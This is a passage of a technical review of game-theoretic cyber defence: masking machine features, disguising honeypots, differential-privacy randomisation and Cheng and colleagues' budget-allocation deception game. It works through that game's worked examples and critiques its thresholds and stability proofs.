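To avoid listing every plan, Wu and colleagues use *constraint generation*. They solve the program with only a few of the attacker's plans, find the attacker's best plan against the resulting masking, add that plan to the program, and repeat until the two players' results agree. This took 64 seconds for one machine with six features.

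The formulation accounts for part of that time. The attacker can choose the best exploit for each observation separately, so one constraint per pair of observation and exploit would be enough, or 1,458 with six features. Even this shorter program would need more than a trillion variables for 20 features.

### Training a defender and an attacker against each other

For larger cases, Wu and colleagues represent each player's strategy as a neural network. Their method is inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data while another learns to distinguish it from real data. The defender's network receives a machine's true configuration and some random numbers, and outputs a mask. The random numbers allow the same configuration to receive different masks, so the network represents a mixed strategy without listing its probabilities. The attacker's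 network receives the visible features and outputs a probability for each exploit.

Training alternates between adjusting the attacker's network to increase the expected gain from attacks and adjusting the defender's to reduce the expected loss, including masking costs. The defender's network produces numbers between 0 and 1, which the method periodically rounds to "hide" or "show".

The table gives the defender's loss in the four small cases that Wu and colleagues also solved exactly. The exploits and values in these cases are simple enough to calculate the loss from hiding nothing or hiding everything as well.

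| Case | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden | Exact solution | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, 2 machines | 1.88 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| 4 features, 1 machine | 1.44 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 5 features, 1 machine | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 6 features, 1 machine | 1.44 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

The networks took less than two seconds in each case and came close to the exact solution. But hiding everything did almost as well, and slightly better in the first case, because the penalty for hiding a feature was only 0.01. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the networks learn to hide features selectively.

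In a larger and more informative experiment, with a cost of 0.05 per feature, masking that depended on the machine's true configuration often reduced the loss by more than 25% compared with masking that did not. The networks also did better than random masking and a greedy method that could not handle more than 50 features. Their running time barely changed between 20 and 80 features, and rose from about 3 to 12 seconds as the number of machines grew from 1 to 50. There was no exact solution to compare with at this scale. Alternating training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and if the attacker's network learned poorly, the masking would look safer than it is.

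In a case study with 20 features and 19 exploits, the defender always hid the operating system, which every exploit depended on, and the application with the most exploits against it. The defender never hid a port that no exploit used. The attacker responded by using one exploit 85.7% of the time, which needed only a particular operating system, in any version, and one open port. Masking makes exploits that require many specific features unreliable, but offers little protection against an exploit that works on many configurations, so the defender might do better to fix the flaw it uses first.

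Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't easily infer hidden features from visible ones, but real features are often related. For example, an application that runs only on Windows would reveal that a hidden operating system is Windows.

### Making real machines and decoys look alike

Decoys also have features that can give them away. In *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games* (Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2020), the defender can alter the decoys, the real machines or both. A chapter in *Cyber Deception* (Bao, Tambe and Wang, 2023) describes the game in full.

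Each machine has a list of yes-or-no features, drawn at random from one probability distribution if the machine is real and another if it is a honeypot. The defender sees these features and may change one feature of one machine, which lowers the defender's payoff. The attacker then sees the resulting features and attacks one machine, gaining its value if it is real and losing a set amount if it is a honeypot. The attacker knows both distributions and the defender's strategy, but not which machines are real or whether the defender has changed anything.

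A small example shows why it helps the defender to randomise. A network has one real machine, which is worth 10 to the attacker, and one honeypot, where an attacker loses 5. The defender can change a single feature of the honeypot, which lowers the defender's payoff by 1. The real machine has the feature with probability 2/3 and the honeypot has it with probability 1/3. An attacker who can't tell them apart gains (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 on average.

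The machines differ in 5/9 of cases. If the defender always changes the honeypot to match, the average loss is 2.5 + 5/9, or about 3.06. The defender can reduce this loss by leaving some differences in place. The real machine alone has the feature in 4/9 of cases, and the honeypot alone in 1/9. If the defender leaves a quarter of the first group and all of the second unchanged, then whenever only one machine shows the feature, it is equally likely to be the real machine or the honeypot. The attacker still gains only 2.5, and the defender's average loss falls to about 2.83.

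In the chapter's simulations, most of which used two features, masking helped the defender more when real machines and honeypots were naturally easier to tell apart. Altering both kinds of machine was only slightly better than altering honeypots alone when the costs were similar, but much better when the defender could change one feature only on real machines and the other only on honeypots. For instance, a honeypot with little processing power may be impossible to speed up, but an administrator could slow the real machine to match, at some inconvenience to its users. When the same feature could not be changed on either kind of machine, the defender could do little to hide a large difference.

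The method is limited to small networks because it has to consider 2ᵏⁿ starting networks for *k* machines with *n* features each. The same kind of growth makes Wu and colleagues' exact method impractical.

### Limiting what a changing network reveals

In the games above, the attacker acts once. Ye and colleagues consider repeated attacks on a network that gains and loses machines. To limit what the attacker can infer from these changes, they use *differential privacy*, a technique developed to protect individual records in databases.

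A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set of outputs Ω,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ Ω] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ Ω].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.3, including a record can make any output at most 1.35 times as likely. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the record was in the dataset could be at most 57% sure after seeing the output.

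Ye and colleagues treat the network as the dataset and each machine as a record. In each round, the defender does the following:

1. Add random noise to the number of machines with each configuration. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, and its average size is *K*/ε, where *K* is the number of configurations.
2. If the new total is larger than the real number of machines, add honeypots to make up the difference. If it is smaller, take machines offline.
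3. Assign observed configurations at random, starting with the least valuable machines. Configuration *j* has a probability proportional to exp(ε*U*ⱼ/(2*NH*)), where *U*ⱼ is the loss the defender expects there, judging by past attacks, *N* is the number of machines and *H* is the highest machine value. This is called the exponential mechanism.

The attacker knows the defender's method and how many machines have each true configuration, but not which machines have which. After attacking an observed configuration, the attacker learns the true configuration behind it from the payoff and updates their estimates with Bayes' rule.

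The approach randomises very heavily. In one test with 100 machines, ten configurations and ε = 0.3, the noise in step 1 would average about 33 in magnitude, although a typical configuration has only ten machines. About 37% of the noisy counts would be zero or negative, and the published algorithm has no rule for negative counts. In step 3, the probabilities for configurations of ten machines would differ by at most about 1.5%, so the defender would assign disguises almost uniformly at random.

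### What the privacy guarantee covers

Ye and colleagues state that each round is ε-differentially private and conclude that the attacker can't deduce the machines' exact configurations. But the noisy counts and the assignment of disguises each use ε, and the ε values of private steps add up, so each round has a weaker guarantee of 2ε. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the attacker learns from the payoffs of successful attacks.

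Protection also weakens over time. Even if each round used only 0.3 of a total privacy allowance of 1, three rounds would use up almost all of it. Ye and colleagues derive a more generous limit, which would permit 16 rounds, but it is based on the average information revealed, whereas differential privacy limits the worst case. Their main simulations lasted 1,000 rounds. In longer ones, the attacker's gain rose gradually, especially after 2,000 rounds.

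The simulations compared the method with a deterministic greedy method and a version of the greedy method that randomises some disguises. In tests where the network grew from 50 to 250 machines, the attacker gained about 30% less than against the deterministic method and 12% less than against the randomised one. The defender's costs were about 3% and 5% higher respectively. These small increases are hard to reconcile with the amount of noise in the formula, since a honeypot costs twice as much as a disguise. Across all their tests, Ye and colleagues report that the attacker's gain fell by 30–40% while the defender's costs rose by 5–8%.

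The first two reductions imply that adding randomness to the greedy method lowered the attacker's gain by about 20%. The further 12% reduction may not be due to differential privacy, because only the new method could add honeypots and take machines offline. Randomising did make the defence harder to learn. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning gained more than the Bayesian attacker against both greedy methods, but about the same against the new one.

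### How often to change a disguise

Changing a live machine's fingerprint can break its open connections, a problem that the simulations leave out. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Cyber Defense*, Clark, Sun and colleagues include a similar problem in a game where the defender changes network addresses. The defender hides one real machine among decoys. The attacker tests machines one at a time and keeps a list of those that turn out to be decoys. Giving every machine a new address makes the list useless, but it also forces legitimate users to reconnect.

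Clark and colleagues prove that the game has a single Stackelberg equilibrium, in which both players follow threshold rules. Frequent changes are worthwhile only against an attacker who scans many machines.

Even if the defender changes the machines' addresses after every test, the average search only about doubles in length. If one of 100 machines is real and the attacker's tests are always right, finding it takes 50.5 tests on average with fixed addresses and 100 with constant changes. The changes do more to prevent certain discovery, because the real machine has about a 37% chance of remaining hidden after 100 tests, by which point an attacker facing fixed addresses would always have found it.

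## Dividing a budget across attack classes, with and without deception

Masking changes what a scan shows but leaves a successful attack as profitable as before. Administrators also spend money to make attacks less profitable, for example on phishing filters or on spare capacity against denial of service, which floods a system with traffic. An intruder who can see where the money went will prefer an attack that the spending doesn't protect against. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2021) combines this budgeting problem with deception. Its defender chooses how to divide a budget and what the attackers will wrongly believe about the value of each kind of attack.

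### Budgets, coverage and payoffs

The game has *K* attack classes, such as malware or denial of service. The defender moves first and divides a budget *R* among the classes, spending *x*ₖ on class *k*. Each attacker sees this division and then divides their own budget, spending *y*ₖ on class *k*.

The payoffs come from an older family of models in which guards protect physical targets. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes two systems based on those models, one for police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one for air marshals on US flights. Each target has one value if a guard covers it and another if no guard does. Cheng and colleagues replace the guards with money. If *c*ₖ is the value to an attacker of a covered attack on class *k*, and *v*ₖ the value of an uncovered one, the attacker's payoff is

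Σₖ *y*ₖ [*x*ₖ*c*ₖ + (*R* − *x*ₖ)*v*ₖ].

The defender's payoff has the same form, but uses the defender's own values and the total spending of all the attackers. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so *c*ₖ is smaller than *v*ₖ.

An attacker's payoff is proportional to the money they put into each class, so they do best by spending everything on the class with the largest value in square brackets. They would split the budget only if several classes tied for the largest value.

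The formula measures coverage by the share of the budget that a class receives, not the amount. If the defender doubles the budget and divides it in the same proportions, every bracket doubles, so the attacker gains twice as much from the same attack. This is an unrealistic effect of extra security spending, so the game can help an administrator divide a budget but not decide how large it should be. The examples below set both budgets to 1.

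The formula also assumes that every dollar spent on a class is equally effective, whatever it buys. Accenture's *The Cost of Cybercrime*, which draws on interviews at 355 companies, reports that companies saved an average of $2.26 million more than they spent on threat intelligence, but $0.16 million less than they spent on advanced perimeter controls. Finally, the formula assumes that a dollar spent on one class does nothing against the others. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) drops this assumption by letting one defensive resource work against several types of attack.

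### The best division without deception

Suppose there are two attack classes, A and B, and one attacker. An uncovered attack is worth 10 on A and 5 on B, a covered attack is worth nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender spends a share *a* of the budget on A and the rest on B, an attack on A yields 10(1 − *a*) and an attack on B yields 5*a*.

| Share spent on A | Value of attacking A | Value of attacking B | Defender's loss |
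|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Spending more on A makes A less attractive to the attacker and B more attractive. The defender does best when the two are equally attractive, which happens at *a* = 2/3, and loses 10/3. The game is zero-sum, so this division is also the best one against an attacker who can't see it.

The defender's spending here is proportional to the values, 10 to 5, because there are only two classes. If there is a third class, C, worth 4 when uncovered, the best shares for A, B and C are 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and the loss is 40/11, or about 3.64. Proportional shares would give A too little protection and raise the loss to about 4.74. If C is worth only 3, the defender should spend nothing on it, because even undefended it is less attractive than A and B, which still yield the attacker 10/3.

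The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of classes when covered attacks are worth nothing. If the defender covers *m* classes, the attacker's gain *u* and the share for class *k* are

*u* = (*m* − 1) / Σₖ(1/*v*ₖ) and *x*ₖ = 1 − *u*/*v*ₖ,

where the sum runs over the covered classes. The defender starts with the two most valuable classes and keeps adding the next one as long as its uncovered value is greater than *u*.

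Accenture's figures for the average annual cost to a company of nine types of attack in 2018 show how uneven the result can be. Using these figures as the values of uncovered attacks is only an illustration, because they measure victims' costs rather than attackers' gains and depend on how often each type of attack occurs.

| Attack class | Average annual cost | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
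| Malware | $2.61 million | 43% |
| Web-based attacks | $2.28 million | 35% |
| Denial of service | $1.72 million | 14% |
| Malicious insiders | $1.62 million | 8% |
| Phishing and social engineering | $1.41 million | 0 |
| Malicious code | $1.40 million | 0 |
| Stolen devices | $0.97 million | 0 |
| Ransomware | $0.65 million | 0 |
| Botnets | $0.39 million | 0 |

This division limits the attacker to $1.49 million, compared with $2.09 million if the defender spends in proportion to cost. It leaves five classes with no protection, which few administrators would accept. The rule gives this result because it assumes a single attacker who can carry out any kind of attack and would never choose those five. But a criminal who only knows how to run phishing campaigns would choose one of them. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by including several attackers, each with their own values and budget.

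### Adding a false belief

Cheng and colleagues represent deception by a parameter θ, which affects only what the attackers think each attack is worth. The true value of θ is θ₀. The defender can replace it with any value in a permitted set Θ, which includes θ₀, and the attackers accept the replacement without suspicion.

An attacker's *perceived utility* is given by the payoff formula above, with *c*ₖ(θ) and *v*ₖ(θ) in place of the true values. The attackers still correctly see how the defender has divided the budget. They choose the class with the highest perceived utility, but the defender's loss depends on the true values.

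To find the best plan, the defender works through two stages:

1. For each permitted θ, find the best division of the budget, given that the attackers will respond to their perceived utilities.
2. Compare the resulting true payoffs and choose the θ with the highest.

If *U*(*x*, *y*) is the defender's true payoff and BR(*x*, θ) is the set of the attackers' best responses under the false belief, the defender solves

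max over θ in Θ of [ max over *x*, and over *y* in BR(*x*, θ), of *U*(*x*, *y*) ].

The solution is a *deception equilibrium*, which Cheng and colleagues call a deception strong Stackelberg equilibrium (DSSE) because ties go in the defender's favour. With one attacker and nine classes, the first stage takes at most nine small linear programs, one for each class the attacker might choose. Six attackers choosing among five classes have 15,625 possible combinations of choices, so Cheng and colleagues use a mixed-integer program when there are several attackers.

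In the two-class example, suppose the defender can make the attacker believe that an uncovered attack on B is worth any amount *b* from 5 to 8. The attacker then values attacking A at 10(1 − *a*), as before, and attacking B at *ba*. These values are equal when *a* = 10/(10 + *b*).

- If the defender spends no more than this on A, the attacker is willing to attack A. The true loss is 10(1 − *a*), which is at least 10*b*/(10 + *b*).
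- If the defender spends at least this much on A, the attacker is willing to attack B. The true loss is 5*a*, which is at least 50/(10 + *b*).

When *b* is above 5, the defender prefers the second case, and the loss falls as *b* rises. The best permitted lie is therefore *b* = 8. The defender spends 5/9 on A, and the attacker believes that either attack would yield 40/9 (4.44). The attacker chooses B, which really yields 25/9 (2.78).

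This is one sixth less than the loss of 10/3 under the open division. The defender needs both the lie and the new division to achieve this reduction, as the losses below show.

| | Attacker knows B is worth 5 | Attacker believes B is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the budget on A | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Five ninths of the budget on A | 4.44 | 2.78 |

If the defender tells the lie but keeps the old division of the budget, the attacker moves from class A to class B, which is just as damaging. The lie becomes useful when the defender moves money to B, expecting the attack there. If the attacker does not believe the lie, that move leaves A exposed.

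The figure of 2.78 assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. Otherwise the defender has to spend slightly more than 5/9 of the budget on A, and there is no exact optimum, because a share closer to 5/9 is always slightly better. Xin, Xu and Hong (2026), in *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider*, distinguish the favourable and unfavourable versions of the equilibrium, and give an algorithm that finds an approximate solution when the unfavourable version doesn't exist.

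A similar problem arises if Θ contains no largest lie. If the attacker could believe any value below 8 but not 8 itself, the defender could always do better by exaggerating a little more. Cheng and colleagues therefore require Θ to include its limits.

### Which lie is best

Overstating B's value diverts the attacker to a class that matters less, but understating it can work even better. Suppose the defender may report any value for B from 2 to 8, which is up to 3 away from the true value in either direction.

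| Belief about uncovered B | Share spent on A | Class attacked | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/6 | A | 1.67 |
| 5 (the truth) | 2/3 | Either | 3.33 |
| 8 | 5/9 | B | 2.78 |

An attacker who thinks B is nearly worthless will attack A even when the defender has spent most of the budget there. The defender can then leave B almost unprotected. The attacker gets 1.67 from attacking A, although attacking B would actually yield 4.17. The deception equilibrium is therefore at *b* = 2, although the lie is no larger than the one at *b* = 8.

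Only the ratio between the two perceived values affects the attacker's choice in this example. Making A seem worth 6.25 instead of 10 would have the same effect as making B seem worth 8 instead of 5, so an administrator could choose whichever deception was easier.

The benefit doesn't depend on the attacker seeing how the defender divided the budget. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, study a defender who shows the attacker a false payoff table that can differ from the true one only by a limited amount. The attacker responds with the mixed strategy that would guarantee the highest expected payoff if the false table were true. In the two-class example with *b* = 8, this attacker would choose A with probability 4/9 and B with 5/9. The defender's best reply is to put the whole budget on A. The expected loss is 5 × 5/9 = 25/9, the same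 as before, though the budget is divided very differently.

The attacker in both models accepts the false values and infers nothing from the defender's behaviour. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), by contrast, the attacker updates their beliefs after watching the defender move resources, and the defender deceives only as far as doing so still benefits them.

### The deception threshold

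In the original two-class example, any exaggeration reduces the loss, which falls from 3.33 to 3.31 if the attacker believes that B is worth 5.1. In other cases a small lie has no effect, because the attacker prefers one class so strongly that a slight change in perceived values doesn't alter their choice. Cheng and colleagues call the range of these ineffective lies the robustness set of the equilibrium. The boundary of the set is the *deception threshold*, and they derive a size of lie that is guaranteed to fall within the set.

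Let *g*₁ be the true value to the attacker of their best class under the defender's best open division, and *g*₂ the value of the next best. Let ς be the fastest rate at which a change in θ can alter any of the perceived values. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A lie of size *d* changes the perceived value of each covered or uncovered attack by at most ς*d*. What an attacker expects from a class is a weighted average of the two, so this also changes by at most ς*d*.
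2. In the worst case, the lie lowers the best class by ς*d* and raises its rival by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by 2ς*d*.
3. The attacker's choice cannot change as long as 2ς*d* is smaller than *g*₁ − *g*₂.

This gives the guaranteed bound

Δθ = (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/(2ς).

With several attackers, the defender calculates this for each one and takes the smallest result. The published formula also divides by the defender's budget *R*, but *g*₁ and *g*₂ are proportional to *R*, so the size of the budget does not affect the threshold.

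The argument so far assumes a fixed division of the budget, but a deceptive defender can change the division as well as lie. Cheng and colleagues close this gap with the strong assumption that one class is at least as attractive to every attacker when fully covered as any other class is when uncovered. The attackers then choose that class however the defender divides the budget, so an honest defender spends the whole budget on it. This makes that class as unattractive as possible and leaves the others as attractive as possible. If a lie can't change the attackers' choice under this division, it can't do so under any other.

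The two-class example satisfies the assumption if a covered attack on A still gives the attacker 6. Attacking A then yields 10 − 4*a*, which is never less than 6, while attacking B yields at most 5. The honest defender puts the whole budget on A and loses 6.

| Belief about uncovered B | Share spent on A | Class attacked | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the truth) | 1 | A | 6 |
| 5.9 | 1 | A | 6 |
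| 6 | 1 | B | 5 |
| 8 | 5/6 | B | 4.17 |

Raising B's perceived value by less than 1 gains nothing. At exactly 1, the attacker is indifferent and breaks the tie in favour of B, so the loss drops from 6 to 5. The formula guarantees only half of this range, because the gap is 6 − 5 = 1 and ς is 1, which gives Δθ = 0.5. The formula is cautious because it allows for a lie that makes A look worse and B look better. Such a lie would change the attacker's choice at 0.5, but this one affects only B.

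### How much depends on one dominant class

Without the assumption, the formula can give a wrong answer. In the earlier example with three classes, uncovered attacks are worth 10, 5 and 3, and covered attacks are worth nothing. The best open division leaves A and B tied at 10/3 and C at 3. The gap between the tied classes and C is 1/3, so the formula would imply that no lie smaller than 1/6 can help. But exaggerating B's value by 0.1 does help, because A and B are tied and the slightest change switches the attacker from one to the other.

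In this example, a lie about C must reach a threshold before it helps. The attacker ignores C until they believe it is worth at least 10/3, at which point the defender can divert them to it and lose 3 instead of 3.33. An administrator who has already balanced the budget between several classes can therefore benefit if the attacker slightly misjudges any of those classes, but it takes a larger misjudgement to draw the attacker to a class they would otherwise ignore.

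The assumption also removes the problem the budget game was meant to solve, because an honest defender has no reason to divide the budget if one class attracts every attacker even when fully covered. The threshold result therefore compares deception with spending the whole budget on that class, not with a balanced split across classes.

Such a dominant class may be uncommon. In the illustration with Accenture's figures, malware is the most valuable class at $2.61 million, followed by web-based attacks at $2.28 million. Malware would satisfy the assumption only if spending the entire budget on it reduced its value by no more than 13%, which would be a small effect for a whole security budget.

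### A simulation with nine attack classes

Cheng and colleagues tested the threshold on a network administrator and a single hacker, each with $1 million to spend. The nine attack classes are those in Accenture's study, in the same order, although Cheng and colleagues do not cite it. They took attack values from a range of 0 to 2.5.

The deception parameter runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is the truth. Setting it to θ adds *d*ₖθ² to the hacker's perceived value of an uncovered attack on class *k* and leaves the values of covered attacks unchanged. Cheng and colleagues drew *d*ₖ at random from three ranges, so that the same θ could distort the hacker's beliefs more in some cases than others. They then compared the guaranteed bound with the actual size a lie had to exceed before the defender gained anything.

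| Range of *d*ₖ | Guaranteed bound | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.225 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The guarantee holds in all three cases, but it covers only half of the observed range in the first and less than a third in the last. As in the two-class example, this is partly because the formula allows for a lie that makes the favourite class look worse, and none of the lies here does. It is also because the formula assumes that beliefs change at a steady rate, whereas θ² grows very slowly at first. A lie of 0.1 adds at most 0.01 to a perceived value when *d*ₖ is below 1.

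The three bounds are consistent with a gap of 0.9 between the hacker's best and second-best classes, and with ς equal to 1, 2 and 3. If those values are right, a lie can close the gap only if *d*ₖθ² reaches 0.9, which requires θ to be at least 0.95, 0.67 or 0.55 respectively. These minimums agree with the observed thresholds if Cheng and colleagues tried values of θ in steps of 0.1.

The thresholds fell because a given θ produced more false value when *d*ₖ was larger. The hacker was no easier to fool, since the false value needed to change the hacker's choice stayed about the same. An administrator therefore can't interpret a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 without knowing how much each unit of θ changes an attacker's beliefs.

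Cheng and colleagues also give a bound for attackers who are mistaken by accident, and it is cautious too. They simulated a government protecting five American cities against six kinds of attack, where the attackers misjudge their chance of success. The bound guaranteed that errors of up to 0.045 would not change the attackers' actual gain, and in the simulation the gain did not change for errors of up to 0.075.

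### Why deception cannot lose in this model

In this model, the deception equilibrium is always at least as good for the defender as dividing the budget openly, because the permitted lies include the truth and lying carries no penalty. A defender who finds no useful lie can choose θ₀ and get the payoff of the open division. The simulation's only informative result is therefore the size of the improvement, which depends on how large a lie the modeller permits. In the two-class example, the loss is 2.78 if the defender can convince the attacker that B is worth 8, and 1 if they can convince the attacker that it is worth 40.

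Cheng and colleagues describe the threshold as the least energy that a defender has to spend before deception can help, but their payoff formula subtracts nothing for that energy. The lie that raises B's value to 8 improves the defender's payoff by 5/9, or about 0.56. If the effort of disguise lowers the payoff by more than that, the open division is better, and models that subtract for this effort can produce this result.

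The model also favours deception by assuming that the attacker believes the lie. The open division limits the loss to 3.33 whatever the attacker believes, but the deceptive division loses 4.44 if the attacker knows the true values. If the attacker believes the lie with probability *q*, the deceptive division loses 2.78*q* + 4.44(1 − *q*) on average, which is lower than 3.33 only if *q* is above two thirds. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove more generally that, in their zero-sum game, a defender who assumes nothing about how the attacker will respond can do no better than play the equilibrium of the true game, as if deception were impossible.

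### From a disguise to a false belief

Cheng and colleagues motivate their simulation with an administrator who makes "observable properties of a system such as TCP/IP stack" appear different. But the defender in their model chooses the attacker's expectations directly, whereas in Schlenker and colleagues' game the defender chooses how each machine looks and the attacker's expectations follow from that choice. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether making a Linux server look like Windows, for example, would amount to a θ of 0.1 or 0.9, or whether any disguise could produce the required pattern of beliefs.

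Under this pattern, every lie makes uncovered attacks of all nine kinds look more profitable, because θ is squared and every *d*ₖ is positive. A lie of −0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.5, and the defender can never make an attack look less profitable than it is. This is odd for a disguise, since hiding a vulnerable service is meant to make attacks look less profitable, and in the two-class example playing down a class worked better than exaggerating it.

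A disguised TCP/IP stack is also irrelevant to several of the attack classes. A thief who takes a laptop from a car has not scanned it first, an employee who misuses a password may already know what the servers run, and a phishing message works on the person who reads it. In Accenture's figures, stolen devices, malicious insiders and phishing together account for 31% of the total cost. Xin and colleagues treat insiders more realistically, as a separate player who may help either the defender or the attackers rather than as a kind of attack that a hacker can buy.

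A false fingerprint is most likely to matter when the intruder chooses an exploit for a particular software version. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches now begin with a software flaw, more than with any other starting point, including stolen passwords. That share gives a rough idea of how many break-ins a disguise might redirect at the first step, although a disguise could also mislead an intruder who gets in another way and then scans the network from inside.

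Even among the software-based classes, a disguise could hardly change an intruder's belief about one class without changing beliefs about others. Accenture acknowledges that its categories overlap, and ransomware is a type of malware. A server that appears to run a vulnerable version of Windows may look like a better target for malware, ransomware and botnets. To use the budget game with real disguises, a researcher would have to measure how each disguise changes intruders' estimates for all the classes together, and then restrict Θ to the combinations that some disguise can produce.

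## When a deceived attacker has reason to doubt

In the budget game, the attackers accept whatever false belief the defender gives them. Cheng and colleagues also ask whether such a deception can last, since an attacker who notices something odd may start looking for the truth. Their test comes from *hypergame theory*, which studies players who disagree about what game they are playing.

### Players who see different games

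In a hypergame, each player has their own picture of who is playing, which actions are available and what each player wants, and chooses the best strategy according to that picture. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, describe levels that record who knows about the disagreement:

- At level 0, all the players see the same game.
- At level 1, they see different games, but nobody knows it.
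- At level 2, at least one player knows that the others may see the game differently.
- At level 3, players also have beliefs about what others think someone else sees.

Trencsenyi and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. That player should always play paper, which beats rock and draws with itself. At level 1, the opponent assumes that both players know the rules, plays each option a third of the time, and wins one round in three. At level 2, the opponent knows that the other player is unaware of scissors, so they play it and win. But this reveals that scissors is allowed, so it works only once.

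Cheng and colleagues' deception game is at level 2, because the defender knows that the attackers have false beliefs and the attackers do not.

### When a deception is stable

A *hyper Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies that are each a best response in the game as that player sees it. In the budget game, let *U* be the defender's true payoff and *V* an attacker's perceived utility under the false belief θ. A division of the budget *x*\* and an attack *y*\* form a hyper Nash equilibrium if

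*x*\* maximises *U*(*x*, *y*\*) and *y*\* maximises *V*(*x*\*, *y*, θ).

With several attackers, the second condition must hold for each of them. Trencsenyi and colleagues give a stricter definition, in which the strategies must form an ordinary Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. Under this definition, the attack would also have to be a best response at the true values, which would rule out most useful lies.

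Cheng and colleagues argue that a hyper Nash equilibrium has *cognitive stability*, which means that no player sees behaviour that contradicts their beliefs about the game. The players can disagree about what the game is, as long as each behaves as the others expect.

They also give a condition under which a deception equilibrium is stable in this sense. For each attack class, consider the defender's payoff from an attack on that class when it is fully covered. The deception is stable if the defender can lure every attacker to the class where this payoff is highest. The defender can then spend the whole budget there and get the highest payoff in the game, so they have no reason to change either the budget or the lie.

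One simulation, with two targets and two attackers, shows how the condition can fail. The first attacker gains 3 or 4 from target 1, depending on coverage, but 1 or 2 from target 2, and so always attacks target 1. If a covered attack is worth 3 to the defender on target 1 and 6 on target 2, the defender wants both attackers to choose target 2 but can't lure the first one there, and no deception equilibrium is stable. If the defender's values are 3.2 and 2 instead, the defender prefers attacks on target 1, and a stable deception exists.

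Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 random games for each of several settings, with up to five attack classes and five attackers. The deception equilibrium was stable whenever the condition held, and sometimes when it did not. The condition held in over 60% of the stable cases.

### A single attacker

For games with one attacker, Cheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that every deception equilibrium is stable. The two-class example, in which uncovered attacks on A and B are worth 10 and 5, is a counterexample. In the deception equilibrium, the defender makes B seem worth 8 and spends 5/9 of the budget on A, and the attacker chooses B. But if the attacker is certain to choose B, the defender's best response is to spend the whole budget on B and lose nothing, so the two strategies are not best responses to each other.

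With the same lie, the only hyper Nash equilibrium has the attacker putting 1/3 of their budget into A and 2/3 into B. The defender then does equally well however they divide their budget, because moving money from B to A prevents as much loss on A as it causes on B. When the defender spends 5/9 of their budget on A, the attacker also does equally well under any division of their own. The defender's division is therefore part of this equilibrium, but with a different attack.

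| Situation | Share spent on A | Attack | Best responses to each other? | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception equilibrium | 5/9 | B | No | 2.78 |
| Hyper Nash equilibrium with the same lie | 5/9 | 1/3 on A, 2/3 on B | Yes | 3.33 |
| Attacker believes B is worth 11 even when fully covered | 0 | B | Yes | 0 |

The loss of 3.33 is the same as without deception, however much the defender exaggerates the value of an uncovered attack on B, because only the 1/3 to 2/3 split makes the defender indifferent. In this example, requiring a hyper Nash equilibrium removes the whole benefit of the lie.

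The last row shows a different lie, which satisfies Cheng and colleagues' condition. The attacker has to believe that attacking B is worthwhile even when the whole budget protects B and A is unprotected. This is a much larger misjudgement than valuing an uncovered attack on B at 8 instead of 5.

### What the proofs establish

The error in the claim comes from a proof about attackers who are mistaken by accident, which Cheng and colleagues also apply to deception. For a single attacker, the proof first shows that the defender's division is a *minimax* strategy, one that makes the attacker's best perceived payoff as low as possible. It then pairs this division with a best response by the attacker and concludes that the two form an equilibrium, which doesn't follow. When the defender spends 5/9 on A, the attacker is indifferent between the classes, so every mixture of attacks is a best response,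 but only one mixture leaves the defender with no reason to change the division. The proof shows that the division belongs to some hyper Nash equilibrium, but not that the deception equilibrium is one.

The proof of the condition for several attackers relies on this result, so it also needs a qualification. The proof holds if the attackers still choose the favoured class when the whole budget protects it, because no other outcome can then give the defender more. It can fail if the attackers choose that class only when it has less coverage. In the two-class example, the defender loses nothing from an attack on a fully covered class, so B ties with A as the best class to have attacked. The defender can lure the attacker to B by putting 4/9 of the budget there, but the attacker would switch to A if the whole budget went to B.

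The simulations are weak evidence against this objection. Cheng and colleagues do not say how much coverage the favoured class had when they checked whether the lure worked. Some of their settings had only one attack class, so the players had no choices to make and every outcome was stable.

### Would the attacker notice?

A deception equilibrium can fail this test without looking suspicious, because the defender in the budget game commits first, and a leader's strategy is often not a best response to what the follower then does. The open division in the two-class example also fails it. The defender spends 2/3 of the budget on A, but if the attacker then chooses B with certainty, the defender would rather have spent everything on B.

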